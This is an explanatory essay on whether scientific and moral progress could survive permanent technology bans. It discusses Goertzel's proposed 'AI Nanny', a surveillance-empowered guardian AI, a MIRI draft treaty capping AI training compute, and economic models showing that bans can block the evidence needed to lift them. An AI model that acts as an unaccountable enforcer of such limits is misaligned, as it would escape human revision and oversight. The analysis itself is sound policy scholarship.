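# Whether moral and scientific progress can continue under permanent AI-enforced limits on technology

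## What a permanent limit on technology would be, and what revising it would take

A permanent limit on technology is a ban on some technology, or a cap on its power, with no set end date. "Permanent" describes the rule as written, and later generations may still revise it by loosening, tightening or ending it. A moratorium, which is more familiar, is a pause on a line of research that the people who impose it usually expect to lift. Proposals for permanent limits come mainly from writers who worry about catastrophe, and some would hand enforcement to a guardian AI, an AI system with the power and the mandate to stop people anywhere from developing certain technologies.

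The first version of such a rule would be based on the science and morals of its time, and parts of both would probably turn out to be mistaken. Later generations could correct the rule if the restricted world kept producing new knowledge, new ways of living and changed moral views. Otherwise the rule might last for centuries only because people could no longer tell whether it was good.

### Why anyone proposes such limits

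The usual starting point is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot uninvent a technology once it has been drawn.

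His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has first moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

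- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that almost everybody abhors.
- No dependable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- Human motives vary widely. Many people and states act for money, power or convenience, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would wreck civilization even at high cost to themselves.

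The danger could arise in several ways. A weapon might become so easy to make that a few malicious people among billions would be enough to cause disaster. A technology might give great powers an incentive to strike first, or give millions of people an incentive to do small things that together are ruinous. Or an experiment might carry a risk that the people running it had miscalculated. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but says it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

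Bostrom considers restricting technology as one of four responses, alongside changing human motives, strong global governance, and preventive policing, which in his most intensive scenario has everyone wearing cameras and microphones. He thinks little of a general restriction. He uses "technology" broadly enough to include scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies, so stopping all of it would require stopping nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He finds this unrealistic, and so harmful if it did succeed that it would amount to an existential catastrophe in its own right. He calls that outcome permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the point where its capabilities come close to the most that is feasible. Under so broad a definition, moral progress could hardly continue, because new moral and political ideas would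 be halted too.

Bostrom does support some curbs on what he calls "particularly perilous directions", such as the use of lasers to enrich uranium. A cheaper enrichment method that needs a smaller plant would make bombs easier to build, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly compensate. He also favours differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the defence arrives before the threat or soon after it. He concedes that this cannot deal with threats against which defence stays much harder than attack. A temporary curb is therefore enough only if a defence eventually arrives, because until then the original reason for the curb remains.

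### A guardian AI: Goertzel's "AI Nanny"

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes a possible guardian AI. Its intelligence would be "somewhat above the human level", although he compares the difference to the gap between humans and apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, both online and in the physical world, and would control a huge force of robots. It would also be connected to robot factories, buildings and self-driving cars.

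The AI's designers would give it a fixed set of goals. It would work to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity of basic goods, and it would prevent the development of any technology that threatened its ability to do its work. It would have strong inhibitions against rewriting its own goals, against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and against any action that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

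As that last goal shows, Goertzel in 2011 wanted the scheme to delay the Singularity, the hypothetical transformation of the world by machine intelligence far beyond the human level, until people understood how to bring it about well. One of his five premises was that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable. A year later, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) described both a Nanny that would forestall the Singularity "eternally" and one that would only postpone it. In practice the two differ little, because Goertzel had written in the earlier essay that people could launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries if the hard problems remained unsolved after 200 years.

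A temporary Nanny makes sense only if people keep learning while it is in place. Goertzel argues for waiting on the grounds that two centuries of protected research would give them a much better idea of what is possible. An eternal Nanny could keep the peace even if people learned nothing, but they could then never tell whether it still deserved their support.

Revision is the weak part of the design. Goertzel would have the Nanny listen with an open mind to thoughtful people who believe it is misinterpreting its goals, but this does not help if it interprets them correctly and the goals themselves are mistaken. People also could not shorten the 200-year term, even if they learned how to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years. Goertzel recommends patience in that case. He answers only "Oops" to the worry that somebody might notice a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could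 undo it.

Others doubt that the Nanny would gain any time. *Nanny AI*, a short reference entry by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, perhaps all, of the problems involved in making a safe superintelligence. Goertzel thinks the Nanny is a much easier task, because it would never have to keep its goals stable while redesigning itself into something vastly more intelligent. If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, anyone able to build a safe Nanny would already have solved most of those problems, and the case for a merely temporary limit would be weak.

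### Limits that humans would enforce: the MIRI draft

Goertzel gave a sketch, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk of human extinction from AI, has drafted treaty language. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full agreement, article by article, for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

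The central rules apply to training, the computation that sets a model's internal parameters. The amount of training is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) computers perform during the training run.

| Size and kind of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with code and data; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site; only methods on an approved list; monitoring |
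| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training ("post-training") of models that predate the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |

Leading developers had already trained models above the upper limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Existing models could stay in use, but the separate cap on post-training would keep their owners from improving them much. At the lower end, sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. Any larger cluster would have to be in a monitored facility.

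A cap on computation alone would leak. The draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a little over four years of progress would let a run at the bottom of the monitored band match what had once taken a run at the banned level. The draft therefore restricts research too. The restricted areas are:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
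- ways of spreading training over many sites so as to escape monitoring;
- better AI chips, and better ways of making them.

A technical body would sort this work into research it monitors and research it bans. Member states could not fund, host, publish or teach any of the banned research.

The draft allows wide exceptions. The technical body could authorise training for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, even above 10^24 FLOP. The draft also permits and encourages AI research with a specific application, such as drug discovery, materials science or climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general abilities.

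Humans would enforce all of this, and the draft gives no AI system authority over anyone. It relies on inspectors, domestic agencies, intelligence services and whistleblowers, then on sanctions, and as a last resort on sabotage or military strikes against facilities. Its drafters intend the halt to be temporary, lasting until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, "potentially decades". The conditions they suggest for lifting it are a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring.

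The agreement is still a permanent limit in the sense used above, because it has no end date and no clause that lifts it automatically. Amendments need the consent of every member of a governing council, at first only the United States and China, so the rules stay in place if any member objects. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes a right to withdraw after twelve months' notice, during which the other members may act to deprive the departing state of the means to build superintelligence. The agreement is still only a proposal. When it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still wrote that the political will for it did not exist.

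### What would count as progress

Scientific progress is growth in what people know and can explain about the world. Philosophers disagree over whether to measure it by accumulated knowledge, closeness to the truth or the number of problems solved, but the disagreement seldom affects a judgement about a particular ban. The difference between science and technology matters more to that judgement. Halting one does not by definition halt the other, because people can build a new device without learning anything new about the world, and can develop a new theory without a new device.

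Moral change is any lasting shift in moral beliefs and practices. Moral progress is a shift that is also an improvement, so identifying it requires a standard of improvement. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and that a society improves as its beliefs come closer to those truths. Their critics ask how anyone could check. Other philosophers treat morality as a tool for living together and call a change progress when it solves the problems of common life better than the old rules did. But a society can run smoothly while exploiting people whose suffering it does not count as a problem. A third group judges a change by whether the people who made it had better information, reasoned more consistently and listened to those whom the old practice harmed. But people might do all of that and still arrive at something terrible.

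The abolition of slavery counts as progress on any of these accounts, which is one reason writers on the subject return to it so often. The accounts disagree about harder cases. Progress can't be defined as movement toward what we now believe, because a society that froze today's morals would then have a perfect record. For a rule meant to outlive its authors, the standard that looks at how views change has a practical advantage. People can apply it without knowing the right answers in advance, by asking whether those in the restricted world could still discover that they had been wrong.

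### What wise revision needs

To revise a permanent limit wisely, a later generation would need three inputs.

Anyone revising a limit would need to know the risks and benefits of the technology it restricts. Nuclear history shows how uneven such knowledge can be. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the 1945 test confirmed this. In 1954, as Bostrom recounts, American scientists calculated that a new bomb, Castle Bravo, would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would not contribute. In both cases, a test settled the question. Benefits are at least as hard to estimate, since nobody can observe the cures and tools that people would have found without a ban.

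To decide whether to revise a limit, people would need experience of alternatives as well as a good estimate of the danger. The estimate would not tell them whether life with the technology would be better, or what they would come to value once they had it. Some of that evidence comes from comparing communities that live differently. Goertzel's scheme and the MIRI draft both understandably aim at the whole world, because one superintelligence anywhere could threaten everybody, but this would leave no country where people had chosen otherwise. Advocates of a "long reflection", a proposed period of safety in which humanity works out its values before taking irreversible steps, expect careful thought to supply much of the missing knowledge.

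Revising the rule would also require people able to question it, which takes expertise as well as freedom. If a government banned a field because of a discovery too dangerous to describe, citizens could not weigh its reasons because it could not publish them. The MIRI draft states its reasons openly, but it would also ban teaching certain research. After several decades, most people who had worked in the field would have retired or died, and their successors might have to judge the ban from old papers.

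Without these inputs, a rule can slide into lock-in, meaning that it becomes very hard or impossible to change even while the legal procedure for changing it still works. An ignorant generation could just as easily lift a ban that was keeping it alive. Wise revision favors neither loosening nor tightening a limit, and better knowledge could well lead people to tighten one.

### Narrow and broad limits

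The damage a limit would do to these inputs depends mainly on how broad it is. A narrow limit bans a few named dangerous technologies, as a treaty against laser enrichment of uranium would. A broad limit bans most new technology, or bans general-purpose tools that many other fields rely on.

The MIRI draft is narrow in that it restricts one line of development and leaves medicine, climate science and materials research free to build AI for their own purposes. It is also broad, because other sciences use general-purpose AI and freezing it would limit them too. Scher and colleagues hope that the research restrictions can have "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", but accept that the agreement as a whole gives up beneficial AI capabilities. Goertzel's Nanny has no fixed scope, because it would decide for itself which technologies threatened its work and could add to the list over time.

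Legislators cannot always keep a limit narrow, even when they want to prevent only one weapon. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. To keep the secret, the government must close every university physics department. Once the secret is out and a few cities have been destroyed, it bans glass production, confiscates batteries and sends police on frequent raids into private homes. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, so governments can guard the material and leave physics departments open.

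## How a ban can block the evidence for lifting it

Even a very narrow limit stops people from using the technology it covers, and use is often the best evidence of how dangerous a technology is. If a government bans a safe technology by mistake, people may never discover the mistake, because they expect the ban to prevent accidents and no accidents occur. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly through a puzzle about slot machines.

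### The option nobody tries

In the two-armed bandit problem, a gambler plays a slot machine with two arms that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each pull brings some money and some information about that arm, but none about the other. The gambler has to decide how long to keep testing the arm that looks worse, when every test means giving up a pull on the arm that looks better.

A rational gambler with unlimited time may stop playing the better arm and never find out that it was better, a result known as incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed this for a seller who does not know how demand depends on price and can choose among a few prices. Even if the seller follows the best possible plan, a few unlucky days at the better price may lead him to drop it, and he then gets no more sales data at that price to correct his mistake. Easley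 and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, proved a more general result. Under broad conditions a decision-maker's beliefs settle down, but they may settle on something false, and in some problems following the best plan means accepting that risk.

*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) describes a seller who knows that the chance of a sale at price *p* is either 1.4 − 0.9*p* or 0.8 − 0.3*p*. Both formulas give 50 per cent at a price of 1, so a seller who always charges 1 never learns which is right. If the seller instead keeps to prices at which the formulas differ by some minimum amount, the seller's beliefs converge on the right one exponentially fast. A complete ban has the same defect as always charging 1, because a world without the technology looks the same whether the technology would have been safe or dangerous.

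The same thing can happen to a whole society. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes a situation in which everyone acts sensibly given their beliefs, which are correct about everything that happens. These beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently, and because nobody does, nobody discovers the error.

Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, point out that a government that adopts a bad policy eventually sees its mistake in the results, while one that rejects a good policy gets no results that could correct it. In their simulations, the old policy is worth 0 and the new one succeeds (+1) or fails (−1) each time. When the new policy was really worth 0.5 on average but the government initially expected −0.5, it never tried the policy, even though it valued next year's results at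 90 per cent of this year's. A government that expected −0.2 from a policy really worth 0.9 did try it, and captured about 97 per cent of the possible gain. Patience therefore helps only if the government's initial belief is not too pessimistic.

Their comparison seems to favour trying things, provided the government can survive a bad policy and drop it. Proposals for permanent limits concern technologies for which that might not be true.

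### A worked example

Suppose regulators think a technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. Counting all later effects, it would do 10 units of good if it is safe and 100 units of harm if it is dangerous. The expected value of permitting it is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. A ban is worth 0, so the regulators are right to impose one. They should permit the technology only if the chance of danger is below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

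There is still an 80 per cent chance that they have banned something safe. Without tests, the estimated chance that it is dangerous will stay at 20 per cent, so the same calculation will support the ban each time they repeat it, even if they are honest and willing to change their minds.

Now suppose researchers can run a contained test that gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, whether the technology is safe or dangerous.

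| | Result: "safe" | Result: "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is safe (80%) | 72% | 8% |
| Technology is dangerous (20%) | 2% | 18% |

A "safe" result would lower the chance of danger from 20 per cent to 2.7 per cent. If the regulators permit the technology only after that result, they gain 10 in 72 per cent of cases and lose 100 in 2 per cent, for an expected gain of 7.2 − 2 = 5.2, before subtracting the test's own cost and risk. If they ban the test along with the technology, they give up both the evidence and this expected gain.

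If a dangerous technology would instead do 10,000 units of harm, the same plan is worth 7.2 − 200, a loss of 192.8, so the regulators should keep the ban whatever the test shows. Because the test cannot change their decision, it is worth nothing to them, and they would be right to refuse to pay for it. It would become useful only if it passed fewer than 0.36 per cent of dangerous technologies as safe, instead of 10 per cent.

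Repeated tests could in principle achieve that. If the regulators required three "safe" results in a row from independent tests, only 0.1 per cent of dangerous technologies would pass, and the plan would be worth 5.8 − 2 = 3.8. But it is hard to make tests independent. Three calculations that shared the Castle Bravo error about lithium would all have given the same wrong answer. The tests might also cause the disaster, and a combined chance of about 1 in 2,600 that they did would cancel the gain.

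A ban can therefore preserve an error indefinitely, even if the people who refuse to investigate it are rational. This result depends heavily on the value assigned to the technology's benefit, which is easy to set too low. A value of ten may be fair for one product among many. Anyone who shares Bostrom's view that permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe should use a far larger number for a ban broad enough to cause it. If the benefit were 10,000, equal to the harm, the regulators should permit the technology without testing it whenever they thought the chance of danger was below half.

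### Waiting, and whether a ban is reversible

The regulators in the example decide once, but if they can decide again later, they have a further reason to start with a ban. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained this reason in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year. A developer who leaves a wild valley alone can still build a dam there later, but nobody can restore the valley after the dam has flooded it. When people are unsure how much they will come to value the valley, an efficient policy generally restricts development somewhat. Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by waiting.

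The effect can be large enough to reverse a decision. If the chance of danger in the first example is lowered to 5 per cent, immediate permission is worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, while permission after a "safe" result is worth 8.55 − 0.5 = 8.05. Although the regulators would rather permit the technology today than ban it for ever, they should ban it until they have tested it, provided that the test and the delay together reduce the expected value by less than about 3.5. Advocates of limits can appeal to the same logic, since people can reverse a ban they regret but not a catastrophe.

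But the option value argument works only if somebody learns something during the delay. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, says option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather new information. Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that the option value cannot exceed the value of the information. If the regulators will never run the test, waiting at a 5 per cent chance of danger just leaves them 4.5 worse off. Option value therefore supports a ban only if it comes with a research programme. A ban that stops the research may still be right when the possible loss is enormous, but its defenders cannot claim that it keeps a useful option open.

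The logic also requires the ban to be reversible, but some of the harm it does is irreversible from the first day. If the technology would have cured a disease, lifting the ban later can't help the people who have already died of it. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible, as can the harm it is meant to prevent.

Testing also becomes more expensive the longer a ban lasts, because specialists retire and their suppliers close. The test in the first example was worth 5.2. Once rebuilding the laboratories and retraining the staff would cost more than that, nobody has a reason to run the test, although the law is as easy to change as before.

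Lifting a ban can also be harder to reverse than keeping it, because people cannot unlearn what they discover once it is lifted. So regulators can always argue for extending the ban in case they learn more. This is sensible while they are still learning. If they aren't, the same argument justifies every extension, and the ban becomes permanent without anyone having decided that it should be.

After a ban, people might rebuild a lost field of research in fifty years at great expense, but they could not recover from extinction. The option-value argument, that a ban preserves the choice to develop the technology later, is therefore strongest early in a ban and weakens as the means of reversing it decay.

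### What people can learn without the technology

Regulators can still get some evidence from theory, as physicists did before the first atomic test. Fudenberg and Levine accept a theory as a substitute for experience when strong evidence from many places and times shows that the theory's basic quantities stay constant. This condition is demanding, and nuclear physics meets it far more often than predictions about how a society would use an invention.

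In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes a systematic, theoretical map of possible technologies and the links between them, which would show where the dangerous ones lie before anyone builds them. He would draw on exploratory engineering, the study of devices that known physics allows but nobody can yet make. To critics who call the task too complex, he replies that experts have often declared things impossible that soon became routine, and that the burden of proof is on the sceptic. This reply is weak because his examples, such as Orville Wright's claim that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris, are about whether engineers could build something. The map would also have to predict what people would do with a technology, and Ćirković accepts that the biggest threats might work through society and culture.

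Learning a theory can also create the danger the theory reveals. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire is practically unknown there because carbon dioxide smothers it. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and burn with the oxygen this releases, so a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the sands alight over a vast area. The inhabitants would think this absurd until they had learned a great deal of chemistry, and after that almost any of them could do it. A ban on chemistry would protect them, but it would also keep them from learning why they needed it.

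Evidence from related fields is easier to get, but it can mislead people who know those fields well. Nielsen recalls Admiral William Leahy, the senior American military officer who predicted, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, but his experience was with chemical explosives, which gave him little basis for judging a fission bomb.

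Contained tests come closest to direct experience of a banned technology. Such tests helped relax the rules on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Legal controls on psychedelic drugs, by contrast, held back clinical trials for decades. Contained tests suit hazards that a laboratory can reproduce at small scale, such as a microbe that might escape, but they are much less useful for effects that appear only after millions of people have adopted a technology.

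Regulators might test a ban by lifting it in one country, but Fudenberg and Levine show that such a trial can give the wrong answer. In their example, two countries usually grant monopolies to foreign investors. When one country occasionally refuses, the investors put all their money into the other, so refusing appears ruinous. Economists studying the data would estimate that each country gets a payoff of 3.3 from granting a monopoly and zero from refusing. But if both countries refused, the investors would have nowhere better to go, and each country would get 4. A trial of a banned technology might err in the other direction. The only country to permit it could attract investment and talent from everywhere else, and its boom would exaggerate the benefits of lifting the ban worldwide.

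One trial country is still better than none, because cautious regulators can use the evidence that bolder ones produce.

### Learning from the laboratory or from use

Two recent economic models of AI adoption lead to different advice because they assume that people learn about harms in different ways. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it would then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming. If μ is the believed chance that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it were, then μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ) as long as no disaster happens.

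The best policy in this model is to start adoption in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and typically to speed up only once a disaster seems very unlikely. If the potential damage is large, faster improvement in the technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because the damage would grow with the technology's power and a short delay takes little away from a very large future benefit.

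In the model, every sector adopts the technology at some finite date as long as no disaster occurs, so the model does not support a permanent ban. The dates can be far off, however. In the worked example, with λ at 10 per cent a year, the equation for μ implies that the estimate takes about nine years to fall from 20 per cent to the level at which permission makes sense. With a possible loss of 10,000, it takes about 55 years.

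These figures depend on an assumption that a total ban would break. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however few sectors use the technology, on the grounds that many misuses come to light without widespread adoption. That is fair for a partial restriction, but if nobody uses the technology, a decade without harm is no evidence that it is safe. μ then stays at its starting value, so a sector where the potential damage is high enough never meets their condition for adoption, and the model produces the same permanent error as the bandit problem.

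In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this assumption "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by use. His model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the rate of adoption. When people can reverse adoption, a planner may therefore do best to adopt at the maximum rate, even if they expect a loss at first.

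The payoffs of the first example illustrate this if they apply in each of the two periods and future gains count in full. At a 15 per cent chance of danger, full adoption loses 6.5 on average in the first period, but it also reveals whether the technology is dangerous. The planner continues only if it is safe, which gains 8.5 on average in the second period, so the trial is worthwhile. At a 20 per cent chance, the first period loses 12 on average and the second gains only 8, so the ban is again the better choice. Gans finds that even when nobody can reverse adoption, a planner who is only slightly pessimistic may do best to start on a small scale.

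In a separate paper, Gans finds that rules which take effect after harm has appeared, especially legal liability, work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. He considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can survive, notice and try to stop. If the harm is extinction, full adoption would reveal it only by killing everyone, leaving no one to enforce liability. Nearly all the evidence about such dangers must therefore come from laboratory work and theory, and a limit that also forbids these leaves almost no way to learn whether it should be lifted.

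### Protective knowledge

A ban on a dangerous technology usually stops some research that would help people survive it. Vaccine developers need to work with pathogens, for example, and inspectors who look for secret weapons plants need to know how such plants operate. People may never need the missing defences, but they will if somebody breaks the ban, nature produces the same threat, or a later generation decides to lift the ban.

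A ban can forgo much more than the value of the technology it forbids. Suppose the technology was worth 10 units, and that under the ban there is still a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that does 10,000 units of damage. The expected damage is 500 units. If the forbidden research would have led to a defence that prevents four-fifths of the damage, the expected damage would have been 100. The ban therefore forgoes 400 units of protection, in addition to the 10 from the technology itself. Larger disasters strengthen the case for a ban, but they also raise the value of knowing how to limit the damage if the ban fails.

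However, the research might itself make a disaster more likely. With a defence that good, the research would be worth doing unless it raised the chance of disaster from 5 per cent to more than 25 per cent. If the defence prevented only a tenth of the damage, even a rise to 5.6 per cent would be too much. People who disagree about such research often disagree about how good the defences would be.

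They also disagree about how easily dangerous knowledge spreads. Nielsen argues that people rarely discover new weapons by chance, and that better understanding helps them work out where to look. He cites Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, who told the writer John McPhee in general terms how little a crude bomb would require. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who read the interview, then designed such a bomb. The remaining obstacle to building it was the scarcity of plutonium.

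The obvious compromise is to exempt protective work, as the MIRI draft does for safety tests. Someone then has to separate protective research from dangerous research before the results are known, which takes expertise in the banned field. Careful researchers are the most likely to obey the ban, so after a few decades the people who know most about the technology may be those who ignored the ban.

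## What science loses without new instruments, computing and engineering

A ban on a dangerous technology deprives people of evidence about that technology. If the technology is a general-purpose tool, they also lose whatever they would have learned by using it on other subjects. The size of that further loss depends on whether discovery needs new tools, or whether scientists could still discover a great deal with new ideas and existing equipment.

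### The argument that tools come first

The historian Derek de Solla Price argued that new laboratory tools and techniques often come before theories and shape them, according to *Scientific tools and Innovation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Galileo, for instance, had no theory that Jupiter had moons before he saw four of them in 1610 through a telescope he had improved.

By the physicist Freeman Dyson's rough count, the last five hundred years saw about twenty scientific revolutions driven by tools and only seven driven by concepts, such as those of Copernicus, Darwin and Einstein (Rickard, *An excerpt from a Freeman Dyson talk*). These numbers depend on where one draws the lines between revolutions.

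The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that knowing why something works and knowing how to make it work advance each other. For most of history craftsmen had recipes without explanations, so they could not tell which changes were worth trying, and improvement tended to stall. Engineers built steam engines before anyone understood heat. In 1824 Sadi Carnot asked how much work such an engine could do. His answer helped to found thermodynamics, and later engineers used it to design better engines. If Mokyr is right, a limit on technology can harm science even if nobody restricts science, because it deprives theorists of puzzles as well as instruments.

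The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that scientific instruments must also keep getting more powerful. Once scientists have found most of what their equipment can reveal, they need higher energies, lower temperatures or finer resolution to find much more. If each tenfold increase in an instrument's power brought ten major findings within reach, then after its power was frozen, discovery could continue only until scientists had made the findings already within reach.

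Particle physics has come to rely on much larger machines. Ernest Lawrence's 1929 accelerator prototype cost about 25 dollars, while the machine that found the Higgs particle in 2012 is a ring 27 kilometres round. In astronomy, *Big and Small* (2010) compares ten Nobel-winning discoveries and finds that large facilities became more important over time, although the sample is tiny and the author judged each project's scale subjectively.

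### One case: cryo-electron microscopy

Biologists want to know the shapes of proteins because a protein's shape largely determines what it does. An electron microscope, which Ernst Ruska first built in 1933, can in principle resolve details as small as an atom. But the microscope needs a vacuum, which dried proteins out, and the electron beam destroyed them before it could form a clear image.

Engineers and biologists took about eighty years to get round this:

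1. In the early 1980s Jacques Dubochet's group learned to plunge samples into very cold liquid ethane. The water froze too fast to form ice crystals and held the proteins in a glassy layer that survived the vacuum.
2. A weak beam spared the proteins but gave very faint pictures. Joachim Frank and others wrote software that sorted thousands of pictures by viewing angle, averaged them and combined them into a three-dimensional shape.
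3. The shapes of most proteins still came out as blobs, partly because cameras turned the electrons into light before recording them. Around 2012 laboratories began to use chips that detect electrons directly and record many frames a second, so that software could correct for the sample's movement under the beam.
4. Faster processors then made it practical to align hundreds of thousands of such pictures.

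The findings came quickly after that. In 2013 Yifan Cheng, David Julius and their colleagues published a cryo-electron microscopy structure of TRPV1, the protein that lets nerve cells respond to heat and chilli peppers, at a resolution of 3.4 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). The older X-ray method requires crystals, and membrane proteins like TRPV1 are very hard to crystallise. In February 2020 researchers using cryo-electron microscopy published the shape of the new coronavirus's spike protein within about six weeks of the release of the virus's genome.

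Physicists had understood the relevant theory of electrons since the 1930s, but biologists lacked the engineering to image proteins in detail, much of which came from outside biology. A limit on pathogen research would have left nearly all of this work unaffected, but a freeze on sensors and processors in 2010 would probably have left most proteins as blobs in electron microscope images, even though nobody writing such a rule would have been thinking about proteins.

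### Counting the tools behind discoveries

In *Redefining the scientific method*, Krauss (2024) examined all 533 discoveries that won a science Nobel between 1901 and 2022, and 228 other major discoveries from seven textbooks that list the hundred greatest scientists. He recorded the methods described in each discovery's main publication and reports that all 761 discoveries required a sophisticated method or instrument. He concludes that scientific progress is impossible without them.

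That conclusion is much weaker than it sounds, because Krauss counts mathematics and statistics as sophisticated methods, so even theoretical work done with pencil and paper qualifies. Statistical methods contributed to 62 per cent of the discoveries, and 6 per cent, including Roger Penrose's 1965 mathematical proof about black holes, involved neither observation nor experiment. He also has no comparison group of ordinary papers. Most of those use statistics and laboratory instruments too, so the use of these methods in great discoveries does not show that they caused the discoveries.

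Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, traces the origins of more than 350 fields to methods and tools that made them possible. Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, finds that 149 of the 533 Nobel discoveries, or 28 per cent, were themselves methods or tools. The ten of these that scientists used most often to make other prizewinning discoveries include the electron microscope, the laser, X-ray diffraction, modern statistics and PCR, a way of copying small amounts of DNA millions of times.

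Six of these ten tools cost less than $1,000 to develop in 2025 prices, and most of the rest cost a few thousand. Their inventors were 34 years old on average, and three of the tools came out of doctoral research. If tools like these drive discovery, science could survive a ban on very expensive machines. They also make a broad limit harder to enforce, because a guardian AI meant to stop all new tools would have to monitor doctoral students' research.

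However, the costs cover only the first working version and leave out the industries that supplied the parts. Kary Mullis said that PCR needed little more than a test tube, simple reagents and a source of heat. But the reagents included short strands of DNA made to order, which chemists had only recently learned to produce quickly. Felix Bloch spent $450 in 1946 on the first machine for nuclear magnetic resonance, which reveals the structure of molecules, but radio electronics had just advanced greatly during the war.

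Science seems to be growing more dependent on methods. *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (2026) applies a machine-learning classifier to over 3 million papers and estimates that the share devoted mainly to methods rose from about 20 to 40 per cent between 1980 and 2019. The rise could mean that science needs new methods more than it used to, or that methods papers have become a better way to get citations.

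### Whether prize lists favour tools

Krauss relies heavily on the Nobel prizes, which reward some kinds of work more readily than others. Alfred Nobel wanted to honour a "discovery or invention". Morán-Mirabal, in *Words for Nobel prizes*, counts the word "invention" eleven times in the physics citations from 1901 to 2001 and five times in chemistry, while the medicine committee nearly always used "discovery". So the high share of tools partly reflects the terms of the prize. There is no Nobel prize for mathematics, and theories often have to wait for an instrument to confirm them. Peter Higgs published his prediction in 1964 and received the prize in 2013.

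Other Nobel rules make work with the largest tools less likely to be recognized. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) points out that the physics prize cannot go to an institution or to more than three people. Thousands of physicists and engineers helped find the Higgs particle, but the prize went to two theorists instead. A list of Nobel winners therefore overstates how much of science is done by small groups with cheap equipment.

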